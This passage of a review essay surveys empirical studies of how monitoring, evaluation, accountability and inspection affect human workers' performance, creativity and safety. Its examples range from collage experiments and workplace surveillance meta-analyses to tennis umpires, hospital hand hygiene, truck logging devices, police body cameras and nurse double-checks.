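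Aiello and Kolb (1995), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, found a similar split when a computer did the watching instead of a person. Students entered data at a terminal, and the researchers told some of them that the computer was monitoring their work. Monitored students keyed more than unmonitored ones among those skilled at the task, but less among the less skilled. A firm that averaged the two groups might conclude that monitoring has no effect. The study also mainly measured the quantity of work, for which the evidence of a benefit is strongest. The experiments on audiences suggest that being watched slightly lowers the quality of difficult work.

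### Expected evaluation and creative work

Zajonc's account is hard to apply to creative work because there may be no well-practised response to strengthen. In *Effects of External Evaluation on Artistic Creativity*, Teresa Amabile (1979) asked 95 women students to make paper collages. Only some of them expected experts to evaluate the result. Artists then rated all the collages for creativity without knowing which group had made them. The students who expected evaluation generally produced less creative work.

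The pattern reversed in one group that expected evaluation. Amabile had told these students exactly what would make a collage count as creative, and their collages received high ratings. Evaluation may be harmless when people know the standard, or the students may simply have followed the instructions, in which case the judges were rating compliance. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and the same doubt applies to any workplace that publishes its scoring criteria and then sees scores rise.

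In *Social Influences on Creativity*, Amabile, Goldfarb and Brackfield (1990) varied both whether people expected to be evaluated and whether they were watched, so that the two effects could be separated. People who expected experts to evaluate their work wrote less creative poems and made less creative collages. There was weaker evidence that being watched reduced creativity by itself.

The purpose of an evaluation also affects creativity. Shalley and Perry-Smith (2001), in *Effects of Social-Psychological Factors on Creative Performance*, told some participants to expect feedback that would help them develop their skills, and others to expect a judgment of how they measured up. Those who expected helpful feedback were more creative. This fits Frey and Jegen's distinction between supportive and controlling interventions. Here the researchers decided in advance which condition was supportive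 and which was controlling, so the result could have contradicted the theory.

*The Relationship Between Stressors and Creativity* (Byron, Khazanchi and Nazarian, 2010) pooled 76 experiments and found that mild evaluation improved creative performance compared with none, while strong evaluation reduced it. Any loss of people's sense of control over the situation lowered creativity, and greater losses lowered it more. Amabile's early result therefore doesn't apply to every kind of evaluation. A light review of a design may help the designer, but a severe one is likely to make her choose safer ideas.

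### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to somebody else. In a review of the experiments, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that it improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must be well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask for an explanation, and it must care more about how they reached the judgment than about whether it turned out well.

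Each condition blocks an easier way of satisfying the overseer. If people know what the audience thinks, they can agree with it. If they have already committed to a decision, they tend to spend their effort defending it. An audience that knows little about the subject may accept an impressive explanation instead of a good one.

Thinking harder doesn't guarantee a better answer. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked people to predict students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant facts. Those who expected to explain their predictions made more use of the irrelevant facts because they were trying to take everything into account.

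The case for judging people by their method came partly from experiments on sunk costs. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students choose a product to support with advertising money, told them it had done badly, and asked them to allocate more money. Students who expected to be judged on the quality of their reasoning put less into the failing product than those who expected to be judged on how the investment turned out. The second group had a motive to keep funding the product because a recovery would vindicate their first choice.

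Later tests found limits to this advantage. In *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) gave people several clues from which to predict a number. People held accountable for their method judged better than people held accountable for their results when each clue added or subtracted a fixed amount, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. People can explain a sum of separate factors fairly easily, but when clues interact they often do better by recalling similar cases, and having to justify their method didn't improve judgments made that way.

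A much longer experiment found the opposite ranking. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov, Patil and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a forecasting tournament to be accountable for their method, their accuracy, both or neither. Over ten months, the accuracy group did better than the method group, and the gap grew with time. Both groups did better than the forecasters accountable for neither. The method group was better at sharing useful knowledge, and the forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the method group and better at sharing than the accuracy group.

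Feedback is the most likely reason for the reversal. In a single session, a person judged on results knows that luck will affect how she is judged, and she can do little about it except worry or gamble. Over ten months of forecasting, she can see which forecasts come true and learn which of her habits work. A rule that prescribes a method is only as good as that method, and it may keep her from discovering a better one. People don't get the same feedback on tasks whose results take years to appear or whose worst failures are rare, so the tournament gives less support for judging a reactor operator by results than for judging a sales forecaster that way.

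### Short tasks among strangers

A session in De Chiara and colleagues' experiment lasted about 45 minutes and paid an average of 17.2 Swiss francs, including a fixed fee of 10. The average cut in response to a supervisor's control was 7.3 points, worth 73 centimes if that part of the session counted for payment, so people could express annoyance for little money. An employee who does the same at work may lose a promotion or her job, so laboratory experiments could overstate how much she would hold back. They could also understate it, because strangers who will never meet again have no trust to lose, and Dickinson and Villeval's results suggest that the damage is to trust.

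The control games also measure willingness, not skill. A worker chooses only how many points to give, and the quality of her work can't vary, so she can't make a mistake or neglect a check that nobody sees. The principal also learns nothing useful by controlling her, whereas a supervisor in a real workshop might notice that a fitter holds the tool wrongly and show him how to do it. Because the games have no mistakes to catch, the net effect of control in them includes the worker's reaction but not the benefit of catching mistakes.

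The other large omission is how reactions change over time. Participants usually react to a control within minutes of first encountering it, while employees may resent a new camera for a week and then forget it, or become steadily more bitter. People also choose their jobs, so someone who hates close supervision may refuse to work under it or leave, and the staff who remain will react less than a random sample of students would. Random assignment removes this sorting, but an employer predicting the effects of a permanent scheme has to include it because it determines who will be doing the work.

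## Field studies of monitored workers

Most research on monitored employees concerns electronic monitoring, the use of software, cameras or call recordings to collect information about how people work. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled 233 results from 70 laboratory and workplace samples. It expressed each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when monitoring makes no difference.

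| Outcome | Samples | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Rough range across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | −0.4 to 0.2 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

Counterproductive behaviour includes loafing, wasting the firm's resources and humiliating colleagues. The confidence interval shows how precisely the studies estimate the average effect. The last column gives the range that should contain about 95% of the true effects, calculated from the spread that Siegel and colleagues estimated. On average, monitoring has almost no effect on performance, but it probably improves performance in some settings and worsens it in others.

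The effects on stress and satisfaction are small. If an employer monitored half of its workforce, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that the average monitored employee felt more stress than about 59% of unmonitored ones. Siegel and colleagues argue that the effects still matter because employers may monitor people for many hours a day over many years.

The meta-analysis also examined the quality and quantity of work separately. The average correlation with monitoring was −0.01 for both. For quality, the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.10, and only four of the 15 samples came from workplaces, with the rest from laboratories. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether monitored employees do better or worse work.

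### What the averages can and cannot show

Only three of the field studies in the meta-analysis were experiments. The others mostly compared people who already worked under more or less monitoring, so their results may reflect selection effects, such as firms installing cameras where staff already steal. All but one of the samples on counterproductive behaviour came from the field. Siegel and colleagues suggest that employees misbehave to get even with an employer who distrusts them, as Frey's theory predicts, but selection effects could produce the same correlation between monitoring and misbehaviour.

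The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies. The task in one laboratory study, putting pegs in a box for five minutes, may be too trivial to worry anybody. But repetitive jobs are also the easiest to monitor, and they may be stressful even without monitoring. Here too, the field studies usually can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of the job.

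The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave feedback and −0.02 when it did not. Satisfaction was also lower with feedback. However, every stress sample without feedback came from a laboratory, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference in stress may reflect little more than the difference between students and employees. Satisfaction was also lower when there were performance targets, though only two samples had them.

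Earlier reviews were more favourable to monitoring. Carroll (2006) found a positive correlation between monitoring and performance, as did a 2019 meta-analysis by Backhaus, cited by Siegel and colleagues. The difference is partly because Carroll studied monitoring as a way of giving feedback. In Siegel and colleagues' data, the correlation with performance was 0.05 for monitoring with feedback and −0.02 without it, though neither differed reliably from zero. Siegel and colleagues also searched computer science and economics databases and left out studies of hand-washing in hospitals, because hand-washing is a single, well-defined behaviour. Monitoring probably has the best chance of improving behaviour of that kind. Nobody seems to have compared the reviews study by study, so the rest of the disagreement is unexplained.

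### Purpose, invasiveness and transparency

Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020). Monitored people did slightly better at their core tasks (a correlation of 0.11) and reported more stress (0.19). In their final article, published in 2023 with more samples, the team found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but still found that it was associated with more stress.

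Their 2020 analysis also compared the reasons that employers or experimenters gave for monitoring. Monitoring was associated with higher task performance when the reason was administration or safety (0.20) or performance appraisal (0.08), but not when nobody gave a reason (−0.05). The evidence that a stated purpose improves the work is weak, because the confidence intervals for these three figures overlap and Siegel and colleagues found a slightly better result without a stated purpose than with one.

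Monitoring is more invasive when it covers more of what people do, tracks individuals instead of groups, or gives them less say in how it happens. Ravid and colleagues found that more invasive monitoring was associated with worse attitudes to the job (−0.17) and worse performance (−0.22). The performance figure comes from six samples, and in four of them the measure was behaviour outside the core task, such as helping colleagues. An employer who extends monitoring from call times to email may lose some of that help without noticing, because few firms measure it.

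Transparency means telling employees what the employer collects and why. Its correlation with satisfaction, 0.38, was one of the larger effects in the analysis. Its correlation with performance was 0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, and only two samples measured core tasks. The evidence for transparency therefore concerns how employees feel about monitoring, and it is still unclear whether they also work better.

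Recent research hasn't settled these questions. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) uses data collected at two points in time from 223 employees in China. Employees who experienced more monitoring performed better, whether its aim was to develop them or to prevent misconduct. Their confidence in their own abilities accounted for part of this link. But the researchers did not assign the monitoring, so good employees may have received more of it or viewed it more favorably. A recent review, *The algorithmic management paradox*, calls the evidence for performance benefits limited and dependent on context. It also describes experiments in which people resisted algorithmic surveillance more than equivalent human surveillance.

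### Cheating and absence when the checks change

Field experiments deal with the selection problem by deliberately varying the monitoring. Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, did this while employees did their usual work under their usual managers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, the study covered 768 employees of an American telemarketing company who phoned potential donors for a non-profit organisation. Callers could claim pledges that donors had never made, and the company checked by ringing some donors back. The researchers varied how much checking the callers thought there was.

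Many employees made more false claims when checks became rarer, like the worker in the simplest inspection model, who cheats when the risk of getting caught falls far enough. Many others did not change their behaviour. Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises trials of this kind, puts the difference between the two groups' responses at 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones.

The employees who took advantage tended to be those who thought the employer unfair or uncaring. Decent treatment may well replace some monitoring, but the study can't establish this because the researchers varied the monitoring and not the treatment. Someone who cheats may also decide afterwards that the company deserved it. Some employees may not have noticed the change in checks, so their steady behaviour doesn't prove that they would stay honest with no checks at all.

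A false pledge is both rule-breaking and faulty work, so this study measured one part of quality, but not how well callers treated donors. In *The Invisible Eye*, Bhave (2014) used call quality scores and found that they were better when less time had passed between assessments. Those records are useful because few field studies score the work itself. But supervisors decided how often to assess people, and a call score may reward keeping to a script as much as helping the caller.

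*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) describes an experiment to reduce teacher absence in small, single-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan. In 57 randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. The teacher's pay depended on the number of days with valid photographs. In 56 comparison schools, teachers earned a flat salary. During unannounced visits, teachers were absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the comparison schools.

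Pupils' test scores in the camera schools also rose, by 0.17 standard deviations, apparently because the schools were open more often. When visitors found a school open, the teacher was about as likely to be teaching in a camera school as in a comparison school. The cameras therefore did not lead teachers to come to school and do nothing, which the multitask model gave some reason to fear because attendance is easier to count than teaching.

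The cameras alone probably did little. Teachers earned a fixed minimum for up to ten days' work a month and extra for each day beyond that. A teacher who had missed most of the month could no longer earn anything extra by coming in on the last day, but each day counted toward extra pay again once the next month began. Attendance among such teachers jumped at the start of the new month, although the cameras had been in use all along. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan concluded that teachers were responding to the money. The cameras mainly helped by making it possible to pay teachers for attendance.

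### Spillover to work nobody checks

Two field studies looked at what happens to the parts of a job that the employer does not monitor, and they reached opposite results.

For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins. The researchers told some students that they would check for mistakes and deduct pay for them, under either mild or harsh penalties. Other students worked without such checks. The researchers recorded how accurately the students identified the coins, whether they were punctual, and whether they stole any.

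Accuracy improved only under the harsh penalties. Punctuality got substantially worse under both harsh and mild penalties, and about 10% of the students stole coins whether or not they were monitored. Belot and Schröder interpret the lateness as retaliation for distrust. Monitoring might instead have affected the students' attention, since a student who worries about mistakes may take longer, but that explanation fits less well with the mild penalties, under which students became late without becoming more accurate.

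This is one of the few field experiments that measured quality directly. However, the job was short and the workers had no prospect of staying with the employer, so the experiment shares some of the limits of the laboratory games.

In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants belonging to five firms. The firms installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by waiters, such as a bill cancelled after the customer had paid cash, and alerted managers. Restaurants adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at those that already had it with changes at those that didn't yet. This natural experiment is valid only if sales in both groups would have changed similarly without the software.

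Theft fell by a small amount compared with the rise in revenue, which was about 7%, or nearly $3,000 a week per restaurant. Most of the improvement came from waiters changing their behavior rather than from being replaced. The software did not monitor salesmanship, but waiters who could no longer steal may have put their effort into selling food and drink, which also earned them larger tips. They may also have thought managers were now watching everything. Pierce, Snow and McAfee considered several such explanations but could not fully separate them.

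The waiters had something to gain from turning to honest work, while a student gained little from returning coins on time. That difference could explain why the spillover was good in one case and bad in the other. However, higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean better work. Waiters may have given better service, or they may have talked customers into desserts they didn't want. Some of the extra revenue may also be money that waiters had previously stolen in ways the software couldn't identify.

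### Factory lines behind curtains

A supervisor who watches a production line can also discourage workers from improving it. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Ethan Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, with open floors so that managers could see every line. Bernstein first placed Chinese-speaking researchers on the lines as ordinary workers. They found that experienced workers knew quicker ways of doing many tasks and taught them to newcomers, but went back to the official method when a manager came past. Hiding the better method took time, but so would explaining it, and a manager who didn't understand it might forbid it.

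One worker said that the line would produce more if somebody hung a curtain around it. Bernstein tried this on four randomly chosen lines and followed them for about five months. Output of defect-free phones on the curtained lines rose by 10 to 15%, and the gain lasted. Workers behind the curtain swapped jobs to deal with bottlenecks and tested small changes before showing them to anyone.

The measure excluded defective phones, so this was an improvement in the amount of good work, but it doesn't show that each phone was better. With only four lines, one unusually able leader could affect the average. The curtains may also have helped partly by keeping out distractions.

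The curtains removed only one kind of monitoring. Workers could still see one another, and the factory still counted each line's output. The experiment therefore supports measuring the result while leaving the method alone, at least where workers have learned better methods than the official ones and testing reveals defects. It gives much less support for leaving workers alone when a shortcut could cause damage that nobody finds until years later. Even where this approach works, managers who cannot see an improvement can't spread it to the other lines.

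### Tennis umpires under camera review

In most jobs, researchers don't know how many mistakes people made before monitoring began, but in professional tennis they can find out. An umpire must decide whether each ball landed in or out, and a system called Hawk-Eye reconstructs the ball's path from six to ten cameras, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. In March 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge an umpire's call and have Hawk-Eye overrule it, with the result shown on a large screen in front of the crowd. The cameras had also recorded some earlier tournaments without challenges, so researchers can count the mistakes umpires made before the change.

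*AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) used these records to compare umpires' original calls with and without review. The comparison covered 698 men's matches at 7 tournaments without review and 28 with it. The data did not list most of the original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the players kept hitting it, the umpires had wrongly let play continue. The researchers used records of challenges to separate umpires' decisions from later corrections.

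Review made it more embarrassing for an umpire to wrongly call a ball out than to wrongly call it in. Play continues after a wrong "in" call, but a wrong "out" call stops the rally, and nobody can know how it would have ended. If a player successfully challenges the "out" call, the umpire must choose between replaying the point and awarding it to the challenger, often with an angry player and a noisy crowd.

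Umpires responded by calling "in" more often on close balls, from 42.8% to 49.0% of those within 20 millimetres of the line. The rate of wrong calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%, for balls that had landed just out, and fell for balls that had landed just in.

The overall effect on umpires' accuracy was small. After adjustment for differences between the matches, the share of wrong original calls on balls within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8% of the initial rate. The fall was not statistically significant. The first version of the study presented it as an improvement, but the revised version concludes only that there is no evidence that umpires became less accurate. That still counts against the worry that umpires would stop trying once cameras could correct their mistakes.

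The effect also differed between serves and other shots. On serves within 20 millimetres of the line, wrong calls rose by 7.3 percentage points, from 31.9%. On other shots within 100 millimetres, wrong calls fell by 2.3 points, from 13.6%, though this result was less certain. Umpires were already better at judging serves, possibly because they knew where to look. If they had little room to improve on serves, favouring one answer would mainly have replaced one kind of mistake with another, though not always in equal numbers.

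The raw figures for every 100 close calls show how the umpires' response combined with the corrections.

| Wrong calls per 100 | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, umpire called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball in, umpire called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

Review corrected only 3.5 of the 12.5 wrong calls, a detection rate of about 28%, even though Hawk-Eye is nearly always right. The system checked a call only when a player suspected a mistake and challenged it, and each player could make two or three unsuccessful challenges per set. Oversight with an accurate instrument can therefore still miss most errors if someone else has to decide when to use it.

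The reason umpires changed their calls is less certain than the change itself. A leading official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. After the screen showed that a call was wrong, umpires became less likely to repeat that kind of mistake in the same match, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call. This is consistent with umpires wanting to avoid public embarrassment. They could also have learned from reversals that they were judging the line too harshly, although learning alone doesn't explain why one kind of reversal had a larger effect.

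The comparison is also mostly between earlier and later tournaments. The researchers did not know which umpires worked at which matches, so a change in personnel could have contributed to the result. When they restricted the analysis to tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of mistake remained, but it was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The shift near the line is plausible and fairly consistent across their checks, but its exact size is uncertain.

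Almog and colleagues then calculated how the umpires' response to review changed its value. If umpires had kept making the same mistakes, 10.2 calls per 100 would have been wrong after corrections. The actual figure was 9.0, so if all mistakes are equally bad, the response made review more valuable. But umpires also made more of one kind of mistake, calling a ball in when it was out. If that is more than about four times as bad as wrongly calling a ball out, the response made review less valuable.

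The researchers illustrate this with a charge of $50,000 for a week on one court. If a wrong "out" call costs an organiser $400 and a wrong "in" call $4,000, the system would pay for itself if umpires behaved as before, but lose money once they began to avoid the more embarrassing wrong "out" calls. The same applies wherever review makes one mistake more uncomfortable than another. A doctor who answers publicly for missed tumours but never for unnecessary biopsies has reason to order more biopsies, and a count of missed tumours would show the improvement but not the additional unnecessary biopsies.

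## Field studies of inspection and monitoring for safety

Serious injuries and deaths are much rarer than the sales, attendance and line calls that researchers can count at a few workplaces, so a study of whether oversight makes work safer usually needs records from hundreds of firms or hospitals. Many researchers measure compliance with a safety rule instead, because it is cheaper.

### Workplace and hospital inspections

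Safety agencies often inspect a workplace after an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms tend to be more dangerous than others. AISP's *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons between inspected and uninspected firms can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

California's safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, according to the US Department of Labor's review of the study. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment or firms' survival.

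The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which can also fall when employers discourage people from claiming. That would probably deter people with minor injuries first, which would raise the average cost of a claim. But if claims fell by 9.5% and their total cost by 26%, the average cost fell by about 18%, which is evidence against that explanation.

The study is not quite a randomized experiment, because the researchers did not have the list from which the agency randomly selected firms and had to find comparison firms themselves. Some of those may have been on the list but not been inspected, since inspectors had some discretion. The US Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate. Injuries at the two groups of firms had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall.

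Hospital inspections provide a natural experiment. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits each one unannounced every 18 to 36 months. Hospitals can't choose the week, so patients admitted during a visit should resemble those admitted just before or after. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this similarity to test whether inspections affect deaths. According to *Lower mortality during TJC surveys*, the study covered Medicare patients at 1,984 hospitals and compared inspection weeks with the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

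Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the other weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 admissions. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted difference was larger, at 0.38 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

Nobody knows what the staff did differently. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in admissions, so hospitals didn't simply admit fewer patients. Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017) reports no difference in two measures of patient safety, preventable pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggested that doctors and nurses were more vigilant in general. Jena, one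 of the researchers and a practising doctor, had thought that the distraction of a visit might make care worse.

Healthcare Dive reports that teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up this vigilance all year, but nothing in the study suggests that staff could sustain it that long. The comparison period included the three weeks after each visit, so much of the gain probably ended when the inspectors left.

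### Hand hygiene with and without an observer

Hospitals ask staff to clean their hands at set moments, such as before touching a patient, and send auditors to count how often they do. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, used an electronic location system to record hand cleaning on two transplant wards for eight months, whether or not an auditor was there. They found that staff in hallways cleaned their hands about three times as often when an auditor was in sight as when none was. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so it is unlikely that the auditors had simply come at busy times.

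Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied how being observed affected staff's use of hand disinfectant in a German intensive care unit, where dispensers logged every use. A student openly observed the staff on ten mornings. Between 7 and 8 a.m., they used the dispensers 2.56 times per patient when she was there and 1.37 times on other days. Use returned to its earlier level as soon as each session ended.

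The student recorded 70% compliance. Rahe and colleagues reduce this rate by 24% to estimate that compliance without an observer was about 53%. Their own averages for the whole session suggest a larger correction. Uses per patient per hour were one third lower without the observer (2.6 rather than 3.9), which would put ordinary compliance nearer 47%. A well-known hygiene specialist had previously recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit, possibly because staff made more effort for someone with more authority. A hospital that published the specialist's figure would greatly overstate its ordinary compliance.

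The staff evidently knew what to do and could do it, so Rahe and colleagues doubt that more training would help. Their study covers only ten mornings in one unit, but *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap in a Brazilian intensive care unit. Compliance there was 64.7% with human observers and 40.3% when only sensors were counting, although the sensors also counted at night.

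Improvements can fade even when sensors identify each person and monitor them all the time. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied such a system for hand-washing in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. It covered more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Compliance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, according to KevinMD's *Solving health care's hand-washing puzzle* (2018), though the researchers calculated that the whole gain would take ten years to disappear.

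Some units stopped monitoring individuals but continued to count how often people used the dispensers. Staats and colleagues found that compliance in these units fell below its level before individual monitoring began. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts a similar drop when an employer withdraws a bonus. Staff may have come to clean their hands because they were monitored rather than to protect patients, or they may have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. However, the units were not randomly assigned to stop monitoring. Managers who had lost interest in hand hygiene may have been more likely to drop the system, in which case compliance might have fallen anyway.

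These studies measured hand cleaning, not infections. Cleaner hands should protect patients, but the size of that benefit has to come from other research.

### Truck drivers and electronic logs

American truck drivers may drive for only a limited number of hours before they must rest, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Paper logs of those hours are easy to falsify, so a federal rule required most drivers to use electronic logging devices, which record driving time automatically. In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*.

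*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) examines the effects of the rule requiring electronic logging devices (ELDs) in trucks. An early version of the study used millions of driver inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. That period covers the months before the rule took effect, a phase of light enforcement and the start of strict enforcement. Many large carriers already had the devices, so the researchers could compare them with smaller carriers, for whom the rule changed more.

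The worst violations of the driving limits fell by about 36% soon after the electronic logging device (ELD) rule took effect and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* in MH&L News. But crashes did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they rose by 11.6% among the smallest operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks.

The proposed explanation is that drivers sped up because they could no longer cover extra miles by hiding extra hours. Criminologists call this offence displacement: when the authorities make one offence harder to commit, some people commit another. Suppose a driver used to cover 550 miles in ten hours, at 55 miles an hour, and hid the last hour from the log. If the device stops her from hiding that hour, she has to average about 61 miles an hour to arrive the same day.

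Inspection records support this. Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving increased, with larger increases among small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before. The increase also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, because a driver under time pressure can rest less or drive less carefully, and the device recorded only how much the driver rested.

The evidence that the rule failed to improve safety is stronger than the evidence that it made roads more dangerous. The early version of the study reported no decrease in crashes for small carriers, but no clear increase either. The data end within months of the start of strict enforcement, and Balthrop said only that the rule "did not immediately achieve its goal". Drivers and their customers may have adjusted later, for example by planning longer delivery times. Speeding and crashes rose among the same kinds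 of carrier, which is consistent with speeding causing the extra crashes but doesn't prove it. The rule may also have reduced crashes caused by fatigue, with an increase in crashes caused by haste hiding that reduction in the total.

### Police officers with body cameras

Advocates of police body cameras expected officers to use less force, and the public to behave better, if both knew they were being recorded. A 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, described in Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*, had suggested a calming effect. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) ran a much larger test in Washington, DC, reported in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months.

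Officers with cameras had 74 more recorded uses of force per 1,000 officers per year than those without. The standard error was 87, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 fewer to about 240 more. They also had 57 more complaints per 1,000 officers, a difference that could be due to chance. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, but they provide no evidence of one.

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons why they might have missed a real effect. Officers without cameras might have behaved better because their colleagues had them, but about a third of calls involved only officers without cameras, and neither group's record changed when the cameras were introduced. Bystanders' phones and street cameras might already have had the same effect, but then body cameras should have made more difference at night, when fewer other cameras can record events, and they didn't.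 Officers might also have left their cameras off, but most switched them on as required.

Officers report their own use of force, which makes the measure less reliable. An officer who knows that a recording exists may report a shove that she would once have left out, so better reporting could hide a fall in actual force. Yokum and colleagues think a large hidden effect is implausible, but their records don't cover unreported incidents.

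The cameras also produced far more footage than supervisors could watch. Officers assigned to wear them each uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging over 11 minutes. For 1,189 officers, that is about 145,000 hours a year, which would take about 80 people working full time to watch. An officer might reasonably have assumed that nobody would watch the video of an encounter unless someone complained.

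### Two nurses checking one dose

Children's hospitals around the world have long required a second nurse to check many medicines before the first nurse gives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) tested whether these checks prevent mistakes. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients.

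Nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but the second nurse rarely worked out the dose independently, without knowing the first nurse's answer. Most checks were "primed", meaning that the second nurse already had information from the first that could influence the check. IVTeam's *Double-checking and medication administration errors* reports that primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each primed check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and interrupted whatever the second nurse was doing.

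Patient Safety Learning (2020) reports that errors were fewer and less serious when nurses did a second check that the rules did not require. This may be because a nurse who asks for help with an odd-looking dose gets a real second opinion. But careful nurses may be more likely to ask, and they would make fewer errors even without help. Selection could also affect the main comparison, because hospitals require double-checks for riskier medicines. This might make the checks look less useful than they are.

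Other research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 studies, which varied widely in quality, and only three were randomized. The poor result for primed checks is believable mainly because simple arithmetic shows why it is likely.

Suppose each nurse misses 10% of wrong doses. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now suppose that the same things mislead both, such as a confusing label or the first nurse's stated answer. If p is the chance that one nurse misses a wrong dose and r is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

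p² + r·p·(1 − p)

With p at 10% and r at 0.5, this is 5.5%. The second nurse still helps, but she lets through more than five times as many wrong doses as an independent checker would. If she always accepts the first nurse's answer, r is 1 and her check catches nothing the first nurse missed.

The table shows how many of 1,000 wrong doses reach a child, and what happens if both nurses become less careful because each relies on the other.

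| | Each nurse misses 10% | Each nurse misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 10 | 40 |
| Two checks with correlation 0.5 | 55 | 120 |
| Second nurse copies the first | 100 | 200 |

One careful nurse working alone would miss 100 wrong doses. Two nurses with correlated errors would together miss more than 100 if each missed more than about 17% of wrong doses.

### Why extra guards can reduce safety

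After the attacks of September 2001 led to calls for more guards at nuclear sites, Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. He described three ways this can happen.

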